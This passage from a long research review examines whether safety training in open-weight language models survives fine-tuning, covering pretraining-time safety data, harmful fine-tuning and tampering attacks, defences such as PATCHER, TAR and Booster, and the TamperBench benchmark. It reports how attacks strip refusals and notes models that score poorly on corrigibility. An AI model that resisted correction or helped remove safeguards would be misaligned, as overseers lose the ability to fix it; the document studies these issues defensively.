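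The proof's result depends on an unrealistic description of the second model. In the proof, specialised features displace all the inconsistent ones during pretraining. Fine-tuning could change only inconsistent features, so the model can't learn the new task either, whereas the real models with early exposure learned it at least as well as the others.

Two of the stated assumptions also conflict. One implies that specialised features are less than half as strong as inconsistent ones in post-training, while the other requires them to be stronger. The argument doesn't need the first assumption, but the linear model only illustrates how separate storage could work and doesn't show that language models store skills this way.

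The model also suggests that separate storage would protect safety behaviour less against an attacker than against benign fine-tuning on unrelated data. Harmful fine-tuning uses the features that handle harmful requests, while fine-tuning on chemistry lessons, for example, may never use them.

### When to introduce safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied when to introduce safety data. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in one version of the experiment, harmful text marked with a special tag. They introduced these data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. The models saw only safe text until then, and another model saw only safe text throughout.

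The best timing depended on *decoding*, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Ordinary decoding picked each token at random from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam, a safety-guided method, developed ten candidate replies in parallel and repeatedly discarded the half with the highest predicted probability of the harmful-text tag coming next.

| When the researchers tested the model | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
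|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training with safety examples | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on school mathematics | 20% | 0% |

Practice from the start probably helped because SafeBeam works only if the model knows when the tag applies. Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using the models' activations. The classifiers did best on models that had received safety data from the start, especially with tags, so early teaching had changed how the models represented harmful content. But these models did not give the safest answers under ordinary decoding. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language before safety lessons can build on it, but they did not test this.

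Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it. The model that started at 0% had safety data in its mixture for all 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60% had it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that the model with the most safety data was not the safest under ordinary decoding, so quantity alone can't explain the pattern. Quantity may still have interacted with timing, and this design can't separate their effects.

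### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) gave early and late models the same safety-related data. Their premise is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many *personas*, or characters with consistent values, and that post-training builds the assistant from these. They therefore put the persona they wanted into the pretraining data.

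The persona followed a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, harm and personal autonomy. Another language model read the first part of a document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing relevant articles. The researchers inserted the reflection directly after that part, preceded by a marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies in conversations. They prevented the model being trained from using the reflection to predict the rest of the document, so that it would learn the same things from the original text as it would have without the reflection.

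The training data included reflections for 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. A classifier had flagged about half of the annotated text as harmful, though many of the flagged documents were mild or harmless. The rest was a random sample of benign text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data.

The main experiment compared five models with 3 billion weights, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens:

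- The ordinary model saw no reflections.
- The filtered model saw no reflections and did not learn from documents flagged as harmful.
- The early model saw reflections throughout pretraining.
- The late model saw the same reflections, but only in a final stage.
- The early-and-late model saw them both times.

All five then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, in which the answers expressed the same persona.

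Each question in one test described a situation and offered four actions, one of which complied with the constitution. The early model chose the compliant action 66.7% of the time and the ordinary model 55.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. On the hardest third of the questions, the early model scored 14 percentage points higher than the late one. A second test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether to hide fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The early model chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the late one.

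However, the ordinary model did best on the dilemmas about *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct or change it. This exception matters because a model that resists correction is harder to repair if its other values turn out to be wrong.

Most of the early model's advantage became visible only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the early model scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the ordinary model scored 49.3%, which is not a significant difference. On the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points before post-training and 18.2 points afterwards. As in the music experiments, testing too early would have missed the effect.

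The advantage on the dilemmas appeared after post-training only when the post-training answers matched the persona from pretraining, not when they were the original answers from the source datasets. Minder and colleagues call the connection between the assistant and the earlier persona *persona binding*. In one test, they removed every post-training conversation that cited a chosen article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles, while the ordinary model never did. Some of what the early model learned in pretraining had therefore carried over to the assistant.

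Timing mattered much less for the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues used than for Minder and colleagues' reflections, perhaps because the documents described how AI systems behave, whereas the reflections demonstrated the persona. Minder and colleagues' early model was also trained on reflections scattered among ordinary text, while their late model was trained on them in a concentrated block in which it learned only from the reflections. Spreading the reflections out may therefore have helped as much as starting early.

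### Values and refusals after chemistry training

Minder and colleagues trained the finished models further on 60,000 examples from a chemistry dataset to see which behaviours would last. Scores on the constitution test and the dilemmas got worse for every model, but the two models with early reflections kept their lead. Early training gave no clear advantage on refusals, however. The attack success rate for direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model.

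Three more results suggest that values and refusals depend on different parts of training. Including reflections only in the final stage improved resistance to jailbreak prompts but did little for values. Changing the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% strongly affected jailbreak resistance but hardly affected scores on the values tests. When the researchers suppressed refusal inside the models, all of them became easy to misuse, yet the early models still did best on values. A developer would have needed to measure both, because most of the benefit of early training showed up in values and a serious loss of safety showed up only in refusals.

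Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured each property. They counted a harmful request as successful if any of five answers was harmful. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, the reported rate would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Counting this way makes small changes in refusal look large. For values, they compared the probabilities a model gave to fixed options, so a slight preference for the right action was enough to count as choosing it.

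The researchers had little choice but to use the second method, because models this small picked the first option about 95% of the time when they had to answer with a letter. To cancel out this bias, the researchers showed the options in different orders and added up each option's scores. But a preference among listed options doesn't show what a model would do as an agent, when nobody has listed the right action for it.

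A lasting lead also doesn't mean that the early models' values faded more slowly. If one model falls from 67% to 57% and another from 55% to 45%, the first keeps its 12-point lead even though both lost 10 points. The early model's score on the constitution test fell from 66.7% to roughly 56% after the chemistry training, though the researchers had to reword the test because the models could no longer answer with a single letter.

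The study's models are also tiny by current standards, and their post-training used only supervised examples, whereas large developers also use extensive reinforcement learning. The confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. Minder and colleagues describe persona binding as brittle. However, the early model's advantage over the late one on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in the larger model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a good reason to test early reflections in much larger models.

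### Early safety verdicts under harmful fine-tuning

Early training may protect refusals better if it teaches the model to check its own output. Li, Tang and colleagues (*Beyond Safe Data*, 2026) inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text. The model learned to stop writing after an unsafe verdict. They compared two models with 1.7 billion weights, one that learned to give verdicts in both pretraining and post-training and one that learned to do so only in post-training.

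Both models stayed safe after benign fine-tuning on mathematics. Under harmful fine-tuning, the model that had learned the habit only in post-training soon lost it, while the model with early verdicts kept it for longer. This is more protection than we would expect from the linear model, since harmful fine-tuning directly uses the features involved in safety. But the model with early verdicts had also practised on far more text, so the comparison doesn't show whether the timing or the amount of practice made the difference.

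In these tests, the protection also depended on the company hosting the model, which mixed a few safety examples into the customer's data and made the model begin each reply with a verdict. Removing both measures raised the early model's attack success rate from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues conclude that their method does not solve the problem for open-weight models.

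### Values taught through documents after pretraining

Training from the first token is expensive, so many developers would prefer to train an existing model on documents about the intended values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested how long one such value, compassion towards animals, lasts. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on documents that linked AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then received ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. The table shows their scores on a test of reasoning about animal welfare.

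| Ordinary examples seen afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents gave a large advantage at first, but most of it disappeared after 2,500 ordinary examples, and after 5,000 the remaining difference was not significant. Between those two points, both scores rose, and the gap closed because the second model improved faster. Ordinary instruction training seems to raise a model's score on this test whatever its values, so the scores are hard to interpret as a measure of compassion alone.

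The comparison has other weaknesses. The first copy learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million. The same Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents and graded the answers, so the grades may be biased towards its own style. Llama had already finished its post-training, so the experiment compares two formats of training data, not early and late teaching. However, one result suggests that the documents taught something general. Models trained on them also showed more compassion towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned, than models trained on documents about urban density. This difference survived later instruction training.

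Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used much larger models, with up to 110 billion weights, and added the documents before instruction training. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules for assigning them. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and taking the cheapest offer led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

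Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew won, contrary to the charter, lowered this to 13%. The model could still recite the charter and still claimed to prefer following rules over profit, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

The difference in size between the two datasets makes the result seem more surprising than it is. The 164 examples were the only ones in fine-tuning that showed which principle should take priority, so they were very informative about the task. In this experiment, the documents gave the model a default that it dropped once it was trained on direct evidence against it. Most conditions had only one training run, and the model was trained on the documents after ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether values taught from the start of pretraining would have survived fine-tuning better.

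Evidence from large developers is also mixed. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which the benefits of similar documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and work at OpenAI in which those benefits tended to disappear when models learned to reason.

### Replay and dropout

Two older methods for reducing forgetting can supplement early teaching. *Replay* mixes some data from an earlier stage into a later one. *Dropout* switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

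Feng and colleagues used replay and dropout during post-training, before the user's fine-tuning began. For replay, they mixed in a small amount of general web text. In the models with 135 million weights, adding either method to early exposure further improved retention. In the models with 1 billion weights, dropout still helped. Replay alone added almost nothing to retention of the specialised skill, although it helped preserve general language ability. Using both methods gave the best retention of the skill, but dropout often made the larger model worse at predicting general text, possibly because the team had not tuned dropout well.

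Minder and colleagues also used replay later, during the fine-tuning that caused the forgetting. They added 3,000 safety examples from post-training to the 60,000 chemistry examples, equal to 5% of the chemistry data. The attack success rate for direct requests returned to about 2% in every model, including the ordinary one, and the scores on values largely recovered. For refusals, this replay was far more effective than early training.

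A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can add such safety examples to every job, but a developer that releases open weights can't make the people who download them do the same. It can publish a suitable set of examples and hope that people use it, but early exposure and dropout are the measures that take effect without their cooperation.

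## Whether durable safety makes a model harder to adapt

Training that makes safe behaviour withstand weight changes may also hinder changes that people want, such as a hospital teaching a model to summarise its records or a developer correcting a mistake. Biologists have debated a similar conflict between robustness and *evolvability*, the capacity to produce useful new variants. Natural selection acts on differences between organisms, so if most mutations have no visible effect, selection seems to have few differences to act on.

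### How robust populations can still evolve

In *Robustness and evolvability*, Wagner (2008) argued that the effect of robustness on evolvability depends on whether one looks at a single genotype or at all the genotypes that share a phenotype. Wagner used a computer to study short strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The genotype was a sequence of 30 letters, and the phenotype was the shape the strand folds into. Each letter can change into any of three others, so every sequence has 90 neighbours one mutation away.

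For single sequences, robustness did limit variety. Across 75,000 sequences, those with more neighbours of the same shape had fewer new shapes among their neighbours (correlation −0.64).

But a vast number of sequences fold into each shape, and single mutations often link them into a *neutral network*, through which a population can spread without changing shape. Sequences in different parts of the network have different neighbours. If 100 sequences each had 20 new shapes within reach, together they would have about 1,200 different ones, at the rate of overlap that Wagner typically found. More robust shapes tend to have larger networks, and across 25,000 shapes, robustness had a correlation of 0.55 with the variety of new shapes within reach.

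Part of this correlation comes from how Wagner estimated variety, which was to multiply the number of new shapes in a sample by the size of the network. Robust shapes have larger networks. Wagner's simulations avoid this problem. Each began with a population of 500 identical sequences, mutated them for ten generations, and replaced any sequence that lost the original shape. Populations with a robust shape ended with an average of 2,118 new shapes within reach, compared with 874 for a fragile shape. Mutations had eliminated fewer of the robust sequences, so the survivors were more diverse.

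A population with more variety does not necessarily reach a particular goal sooner. When Wagner chose target shapes at random and let sequences mutate towards them, the number of steps was almost unrelated to the robustness of the starting sequence.

### When robustness helps and when it hinders

*Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) works out the conditions more precisely. In its model, a share q of mutations has no visible effect. Any other mutation produces one of the K phenotypes, out of P alternatives, that the genotype can reach. A mutation with no visible effect still gives the organism a new set of K reachable phenotypes.

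If K equals P, every genotype can reach the phenotype it needs in one step. The chance that a mutation produces this phenotype is (1 − q)/P, so more robustness always slows adaptation. If K is much smaller than P, most genotypes cannot reach it directly. A lineage may need an invisible mutation that brings the phenotype within reach, followed by a visible one that produces it. The chance that its next two mutations do this is

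q · (K/P) · (1 − q) · (1/K) = q(1 − q)/P

This is highest when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1. This simplified calculation follows only one lineage for two mutations, but Draghi and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated populations of 10,000. When K was smaller than P, an intermediate level of robustness gave the fastest adaptation, and that level rose as K/P fell. With larger populations and higher mutation rates, robustness once again slowed adaptation, probably because such populations already contain many different genotypes.

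The condition that K is smaller than P is realistic for RNA. For sequences of 40 letters, Draghi and colleagues estimated that a typical genotype can reach about 19 shapes out of more than 60,000. It is less clear how well Wagner's argument applies to other traits. *Evolvability and robustness: A paradox restored* (2017) examines how general the argument is and warns that robust traits are also hard to change.

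Experiments show that stored variation can help a population adapt. In 2019, Jia Zheng, Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner used bacteria to evolve a yellow fluorescent protein towards green. They first let some populations accumulate mutations while keeping the yellow colour. Once they selected for green, these populations evolved fitter and more varied proteins than populations without stored variation, which converged on similar solutions. Some of the stored mutations were useless or harmful by themselves but allowed useful mutations to arise in a different order. Zheng says in a University of Zurich account that this lets evolution reach regions of protein sequence space it otherwise could not.

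In other experiments, the benefit was mostly faster adaptation. In *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6*, Goldhill, Lee and colleagues (2014) exposed virus populations to repeated heat shocks, and the robust ones evolved heat tolerance faster than the brittle ones. *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* describes an experiment in which RNA enzymes with much hidden variation adapted to a new chemical environment six times as fast as those with little.

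Diversity doesn't always help adaptation, however. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes bacteria with either one or two copies of a fluorescent-protein gene. Populations with two copies tolerated more genetic diversity but did not consistently evolve the target colour faster. Often one copy stopped working before it could acquire a new use.

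### Why one model may not share the benefit

Wagner found that robustness reduced variety in single RNA sequences, and a released model resembles a single sequence more than a population. A company that fine-tunes one derivative of an open-weight model benefits from the diversity of other derivatives only if it tries several and keeps the best.

A single lineage can also benefit from robustness if it has enough time. Wagner simulated populations of only ten sequences, with mutations so rare that all ten were usually identical. Over thousands of generations, the populations with a robust shape found more new shapes. But this required a long random walk in which selection removed every failure, whereas fine-tuning is short and directly reduces the loss on its data.

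Fine-tuning also has less need for stored variety, because the gradient shows at once how to change every weight to improve at a task. For a model, the main issue is whether that change would disturb the protected behaviour. A developer wants the behaviour to resist harmful changes without blocking useful ones.

Some evolutionary theory describes this more selective kind of robustness. *Gene networks accelerate evolution by fitness landscape learning* (Reinitz, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2016) models gene networks that adjust how strongly genes act, based on which past changes survived selection. In the model, this learning makes useful traits more robust to mutation and reduces the number of mutations needed to adapt, but the network may learn the wrong thing from past selection.

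### The geometry of a useful update

Let g be the gradient of the loss on a useful task, and let s be a direction in weight space, of length 1, along which safety changes. An ordinary training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg and lowers the task loss by about η‖g‖². *Gradient projection* first removes the part of g that lies along s:

g′ = g − (g · s)s

The cosine c = (g · s)/‖g‖ measures how closely the two directions line up. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. After projection, the step lowers the task loss by about

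η‖g‖² · (1 − c²)

Protecting the safety direction therefore reduces the progress by a fraction c². The reduction is 1% when the cosine c is 0.1, 49% when it is 0.7, and 100% when it is 1.

Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost at right angles. In a model with a billion weights, protecting a million directions would therefore reduce progress on an unrelated task by only about 0.1% on average. But real tasks are not random directions, and small overlaps with the protected directions add up. If the protected directions are at right angles to one another, 49 that each have a cosine of 0.1 with the task's direction reduce progress as much as one with a cosine of 0.7.

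This calculation gives the progress lost in one step, which may or may not matter by the end of training. Imagine a model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Safety depends only on a, so projection keeps a fixed. Compare two possible tasks:

- Task A has the loss ½(a + b − 1)².
- Task B has the loss ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)².

At the start, both tasks have the same gradient, and the absolute value of its cosine with the safety direction is about 0.71. Projection therefore removes half of the initial progress. In task A, the model can still reach a loss of zero by raising b to 1, but in task B the loss can never fall below ½, half its starting value. The cosine alone therefore doesn't show whether projection causes a temporary delay or a permanent loss of ability.

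Projection can also protect less than the formula suggests. The safety direction may change as the weights move, and many training algorithms rescale the gradient after projection. Suppose the safety direction is (1, 10) and the projected gradient is (10, −1), which is at right angles to it. An algorithm such as AdamW may turn this gradient into a step along roughly (1, −1), which is no longer at right angles to the safety direction.

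### Measured costs of hardening

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* provides the clearest measurements of how well a model adapts after training against simulated attacks, using a method called PATCHER. After all its weights were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems mixed with some harmful examples, a PATCHER model with 1.5 billion weights solved 29.6% of new problems. The paper reports that the defence preserved accuracy compared with ordinary safety training. Mathematics accuracy also stayed fairly stable when the simulated attack had more influence during PATCHER's training.

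Accuracy was lower when the team fine-tuned the model with low-rank adapters, which many users train to save memory. The table shows mathematics accuracy for two adapter sizes and two learning rates.

| Safety training | Small adapter, slow | Large adapter, slow | Small adapter, fast | Large adapter, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.0% | 16.0% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Vaccine | 29.1% | 27.1% | 22.1% | 25.4% |
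| Booster | 8.0% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| PATCHER | 16.6% | 20.0% | 19.1% | 23.0% |

The PATCHER paper suggests that its method is less accurate with adapters because a model trained to ignore limited weight changes may not learn enough from low-rank updates. But PATCHER did at least as well as ordinary safety training in all four tests, which doesn't support this explanation. The explanation is more plausible for Booster, whose accuracy was at most half that of ordinary safety training.

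Vaccine kept the most accuracy, but it was also easier to make harmful. With the large adapter and slow training, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers 51% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary safety training. Booster's rate was 12%, so in that test it lost accuracy without becoming safer, which shows that a loss of adaptability doesn't prove a defence is working.

The team also fine-tuned the models on everyday instructions and on programming, with harmful examples mixed in. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, PATCHER scored 41.9% after the everyday instructions, compared with 35.7% for ordinary safety training, and 29.8% after programming, compared with 26.0%. It also scored slightly higher on a test of following precise instructions. Some of the MMLU scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU measures general knowledge after fine-tuning more than how readily a model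 learns something new.

These results suggest that PATCHER interferes little with tasks far removed from safety, at least in a small model. Solving mathematics problems probably overlaps little with handling harmful requests. A harder test would be a legitimate task that overlaps more, such as teaching a model to answer detailed questions from toxicologists that it would normally refuse.

### Learning a narrow task without spreading its side effects

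In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied tasks that overlap much more with alignment. They compared seven methods for teaching a model these tasks while preventing unwanted changes elsewhere. Each method could use only a small amount of alignment data, which did not cover every situation where problems might appear.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to give bad medical advice but was meant to remain well behaved on other topics. The bad advice stood in for behaviour that is useful in one setting but dangerous if it spreads. The alignment data consisted of about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers.

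In another, they trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, users proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model became better at mathematics but also more sycophantic, and would agree with users' false claims even when it gave the right answer to a direct question. It did the same with medical questions and capital cities. Here, the alignment data showed an assistant correcting false claims about capitals.

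| Method | What it does during or after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data | Adds alignment examples to the task data | Did not protect general alignment in the medical test; giving the examples more weight helped but reduced task performance |
| KL penalty | Penalises changes in the next-token probabilities on alignment data | Among the best in the medical test and promising in the mathematics test |
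| Representation constraint | Penalises changes in the activations on alignment data | Promising in the mathematics test |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient | Best balance in the mathematics test |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of better and worse answers alongside the task | Among the best in the medical test |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the finished adapter onto directions associated with alignment | Worse than most other methods |
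| O-LoRA | Keeps the adapters for the task and for alignment at right angles | Poor |

Azarbal and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned. The best methods reduced this trade-off but did not remove it. In the medical test, training for longer with the KL penalty reduced it further. The mathematics results are less certain because they varied widely across six training runs.

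Mixing in examples of a behaviour may fail to preserve it because the model can learn only those particular answers. Azarbal and colleagues reproduced this in a simpler setting by teaching a model to choose colours according to a rule, then reversing the rule only for prompts with words for positive emotions. The model forgot the original rule for every other kind of word. Adding examples with one word from another category restored the rule for that word but seldom for the rest of its category.

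With five words from one category, the improvement began to spread to others. Words for negative emotions were the hardest to protect, perhaps because they are similar in meaning to the words whose rule had changed. If closeness in meaning corresponds to overlap in weight space, this fits the geometric account, in which protection involves the greatest trade-off when the old and new behaviours are most alike.

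### When the trade-off is forced

A trade-off is unavoidable when no setting of the weights lets a model both keep the protected behaviour and perform the new task. This happens if the two require different responses to the same input. For example, a model can't both refuse and answer the same question about explosives. If one prompt adds that the user works for a licensed mining company, the model could learn to answer that prompt and refuse the other, though someone might then lie about their job. The trade-off may also be unavoidable for a small model that lacks the capacity to learn both behaviours.

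In other cases, the difficulty in adapting a model comes from the method. A model can give bad medical advice and still answer questions about history well, because the two kinds of question differ. The KL penalty achieved a better balance than mixing in data, so at least part of the trade-off with mixed data was avoidable. Early exposure likewise eased the trade-off between old and new skills in Feng and colleagues' smaller models.

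A defence that blocks an attacker's modification must also block a developer's correction if both use the same data and training algorithm. The two produce the same weight changes, and the weights don't record who ran the training. This trade-off is especially important for open-weight models.

### Making mistakes durable

The strongest objection to durable safety is that a method that protects a behaviour does so whether or not the behaviour is right. If a developer's safety data wrongly label ordinary questions about medicine doses as harmful, training against simulated attacks could make the resulting refusals persist too. A mistake in a model's broader values would be worse, since it could affect many situations that the developer never tested.

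Correcting the mistake would mean training directly against the protected behaviour. In the geometric picture, the correction lies entirely along a protected direction, so projection would remove all of it. Other methods might only slow the correction. Users who download the model and have good reasons to want different behaviour face the same difficulty, and they may have less data and computing power than the developer.

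Whether durability is worthwhile depends partly on how confident the developer is. Let p be the probability that the behaviour is right, A the harm that durability prevents if it is right, and B the extra harm from delayed correction if it is wrong. Durability is worthwhile on average if

p · A > (1 − p) · B

If a lasting mistake would be as bad as losing the protection, the developer needs to be more than 50% confident that the trained behaviour is right. If the mistake would be nine times as bad, the developer needs to be more than 90% confident.

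One reply is to protect only a few behaviours that almost everyone would want in any version of the model, such as refusing to help build weapons that could kill thousands. Developers can be more confident about these than about a complete set of values, and so few behaviours should also overlap with fewer useful tasks. But the rest of the model's alignment, including most of its honesty and judgement, would remain as fragile as before.

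Another option is to make corrigibility, a model's willingness to be corrected, durable too. Teaching good values early doesn't automatically achieve this, since the model without early value training did best on Minder and colleagues' corrigibility dilemmas. Corrigibility also wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a model might cooperate fully with its developers while its weights still responded slowly to their training data. The developers would also have to specify whose corrections the model should accept, and a mistake about that could be durable as well.

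Current defences also leave room for correction because they are imperfect. Zloczower and colleagues found that long enough harmful training made every defended model they tested more harmful than it was at release. A developer could likewise correct a mistake by training for longer, though this would become harder as defences improve.

A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping a private copy of the model from before the hardening, which it can correct, test and harden again. With PATCHER, hardening it again would mean rerunning all the simulated attacks. If the mistake came from values taught throughout pretraining, the developer might have to repeat the pretraining too. People who had already downloaded the old version would still have the mistake until they replaced their copy.

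## Judging a claim that a model's safety is durable

"Durable safety" can mean that a model still refuses harmful requests after someone rounds its weights, or that it withstands an expert trying to remove its safeguards. Developers who claim durable safety have to say which they mean. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest safe ratings as an example to follow. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and buyers know that the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

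### Stating a claim that could turn out false

A testable claim has to state which behaviour should survive, what type and size of weight changes it should survive, and how much general ability the model is allowed to lose. The limit on lost ability matters because an attacker has little use for a model that can no longer do much. The claim also has to state how many trials the testers ran and whether the average or the worst result counts.

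A claim of durability might read, "We searched for a successful attack by running 40 trials of each of eight kinds of fine-tuning, none longer than 1,000 steps. No fine-tuned version that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on the MMLU-Pro exam had a harmfulness score above 0.2. The same search raised an undefended model's harmfulness score to 0.88." The comparison with the undefended model matters because a low harmfulness score proves little if the attack would have failed on any model.

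Whether to report the average or the worst result depends on who is changing the weights. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns users who might remove safeguards by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns attackers who remove them on purpose. They think a method that helps only with accidents is still worth having, as long as its developers don't claim that it also stops attackers.

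### How TamperBench works

Hossain and colleagues used their benchmark, TamperBench, to run tests much like the one in the example. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some were only pretrained, and others were also post-trained. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

Of the benchmark's nine kinds of tampering, six are harmful fine-tuning, two are benign fine-tuning, and the ninth manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, a search program ran 40 trials with different training settings, using earlier results to choose later settings. Hossain and colleagues used one fixed setting for the ninth kind because a search would have taken too much compute.

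Hossain and colleagues used an automatic judge to score each altered model from 0 to 1 on StrongREJECT, where a higher score means the model complied with harmful requests more specifically and convincingly. They then discarded every trial that had lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, and reported the highest harmfulness score among the rest. For example, a model that started at 45% on MMLU-Pro had to keep at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the search favoured some badly damaged models, including a version of Qwen3-8B that had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%.

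Hossain and colleagues used 560 exam questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, almost half the permitted loss. Some trials near the limit will therefore pass or fail by chance. Choosing the most harmful of 40 versions also favours versions that scored high on the harmfulness test by chance. These errors make it unwise to read much into small differences between models.

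### Results for ordinary models

The worst score exceeded 0.74 in all 21 models. In the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The average of the best trials for each malicious kind of tampering was 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would not have had to guess the right kind.

Benign fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, though much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 across the two benign kinds. But here too the search kept the most harmful of the 40 trials, whereas a real customer would keep the version that did best at their own task. So 0.35 is closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

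Post-training had opposite effects in two model families. Post-trained Qwen3 models generally ended up less harmful than the pretrained-only versions. With 4 billion weights, for example, the post-trained model's average score under malicious tampering was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the pretrained-only model. Post-trained Llama 3 models ended up more harmful than their pretrained-only versions, clearly so with 1 billion weights but only slightly with 3 or 8 billion.

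This is partly because the StrongREJECT score combines a model's willingness to answer with how specific and convincing its answers are. After malicious tampering, the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B both refused about 10% of harmful requests, but the post-trained version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. At that size, post-training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones, without making its refusals less durable. The post-trained Qwen3-4B, by contrast, refused more often than its pretrained version (15% against 9%) and gave less specific answers.

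Lack of skill can also make a small model look resistant. The pretrained Qwen3-0.6B refused almost as rarely as the version with 8 billion weights, but its average score was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. A comparison of two models' durability should therefore look at refusals separately from the quality of the answers.

### Results for defended models

The five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct came from the researchers who designed the defences. After malicious tampering, four of the versions refused between 9% and 13% of harmful requests, about the same as the undefended model. One of these four was trained with contrastive representation learning (CRL), which groups the model's representations of harmful prompts together. After benign fine-tuning, its average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model (lower is better), but after malicious tampering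 both averaged 0.85.

The fifth, trained with TAR against simulated attacks, was the most resistant. It still refused 38% of harmful requests, and its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. The benefit was larger when measured by a second automatic judge, with an average score of 0.41 under malicious tampering compared with 0.76.

TAR damaged the model before anyone attacked it. The defended model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Some of the defended model's answers were in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%. TamperBench's 10% limit doesn't count this loss, because it compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack. A developer who claims that a model's safety is durable should therefore report how much ability the model lost to the defence and how much it lost to the attack.

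Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models with 8 billion weights. Four, including Booster and CRL, changed the average score under malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. The other two defences nearly destroyed the Llama models' general ability, and tampering still restored most of the harmfulness.

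Some of these failures may reflect the setup more than the defence. For one of the two most damaging methods, ordinary training on the same data caused similar damage, so the method's technique was probably not the cause. The defences also used default settings, which their designers had often chosen for weaker attacks. A fair comparison gives every defence the same chance. For example, *INSEP* (2026), a paper on a defence against the removal of refusals, describes a search that allowed 100 trials for each of five methods.

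Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a much weaker attack and tuned two of the defences to resist it. Tuning helped against this attack. Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the pretrained Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82. Whether Booster protects Qwen3-8B thus depends on the attack, so a claim that it does has to specify one.

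### Why the designers' own tests gave better results

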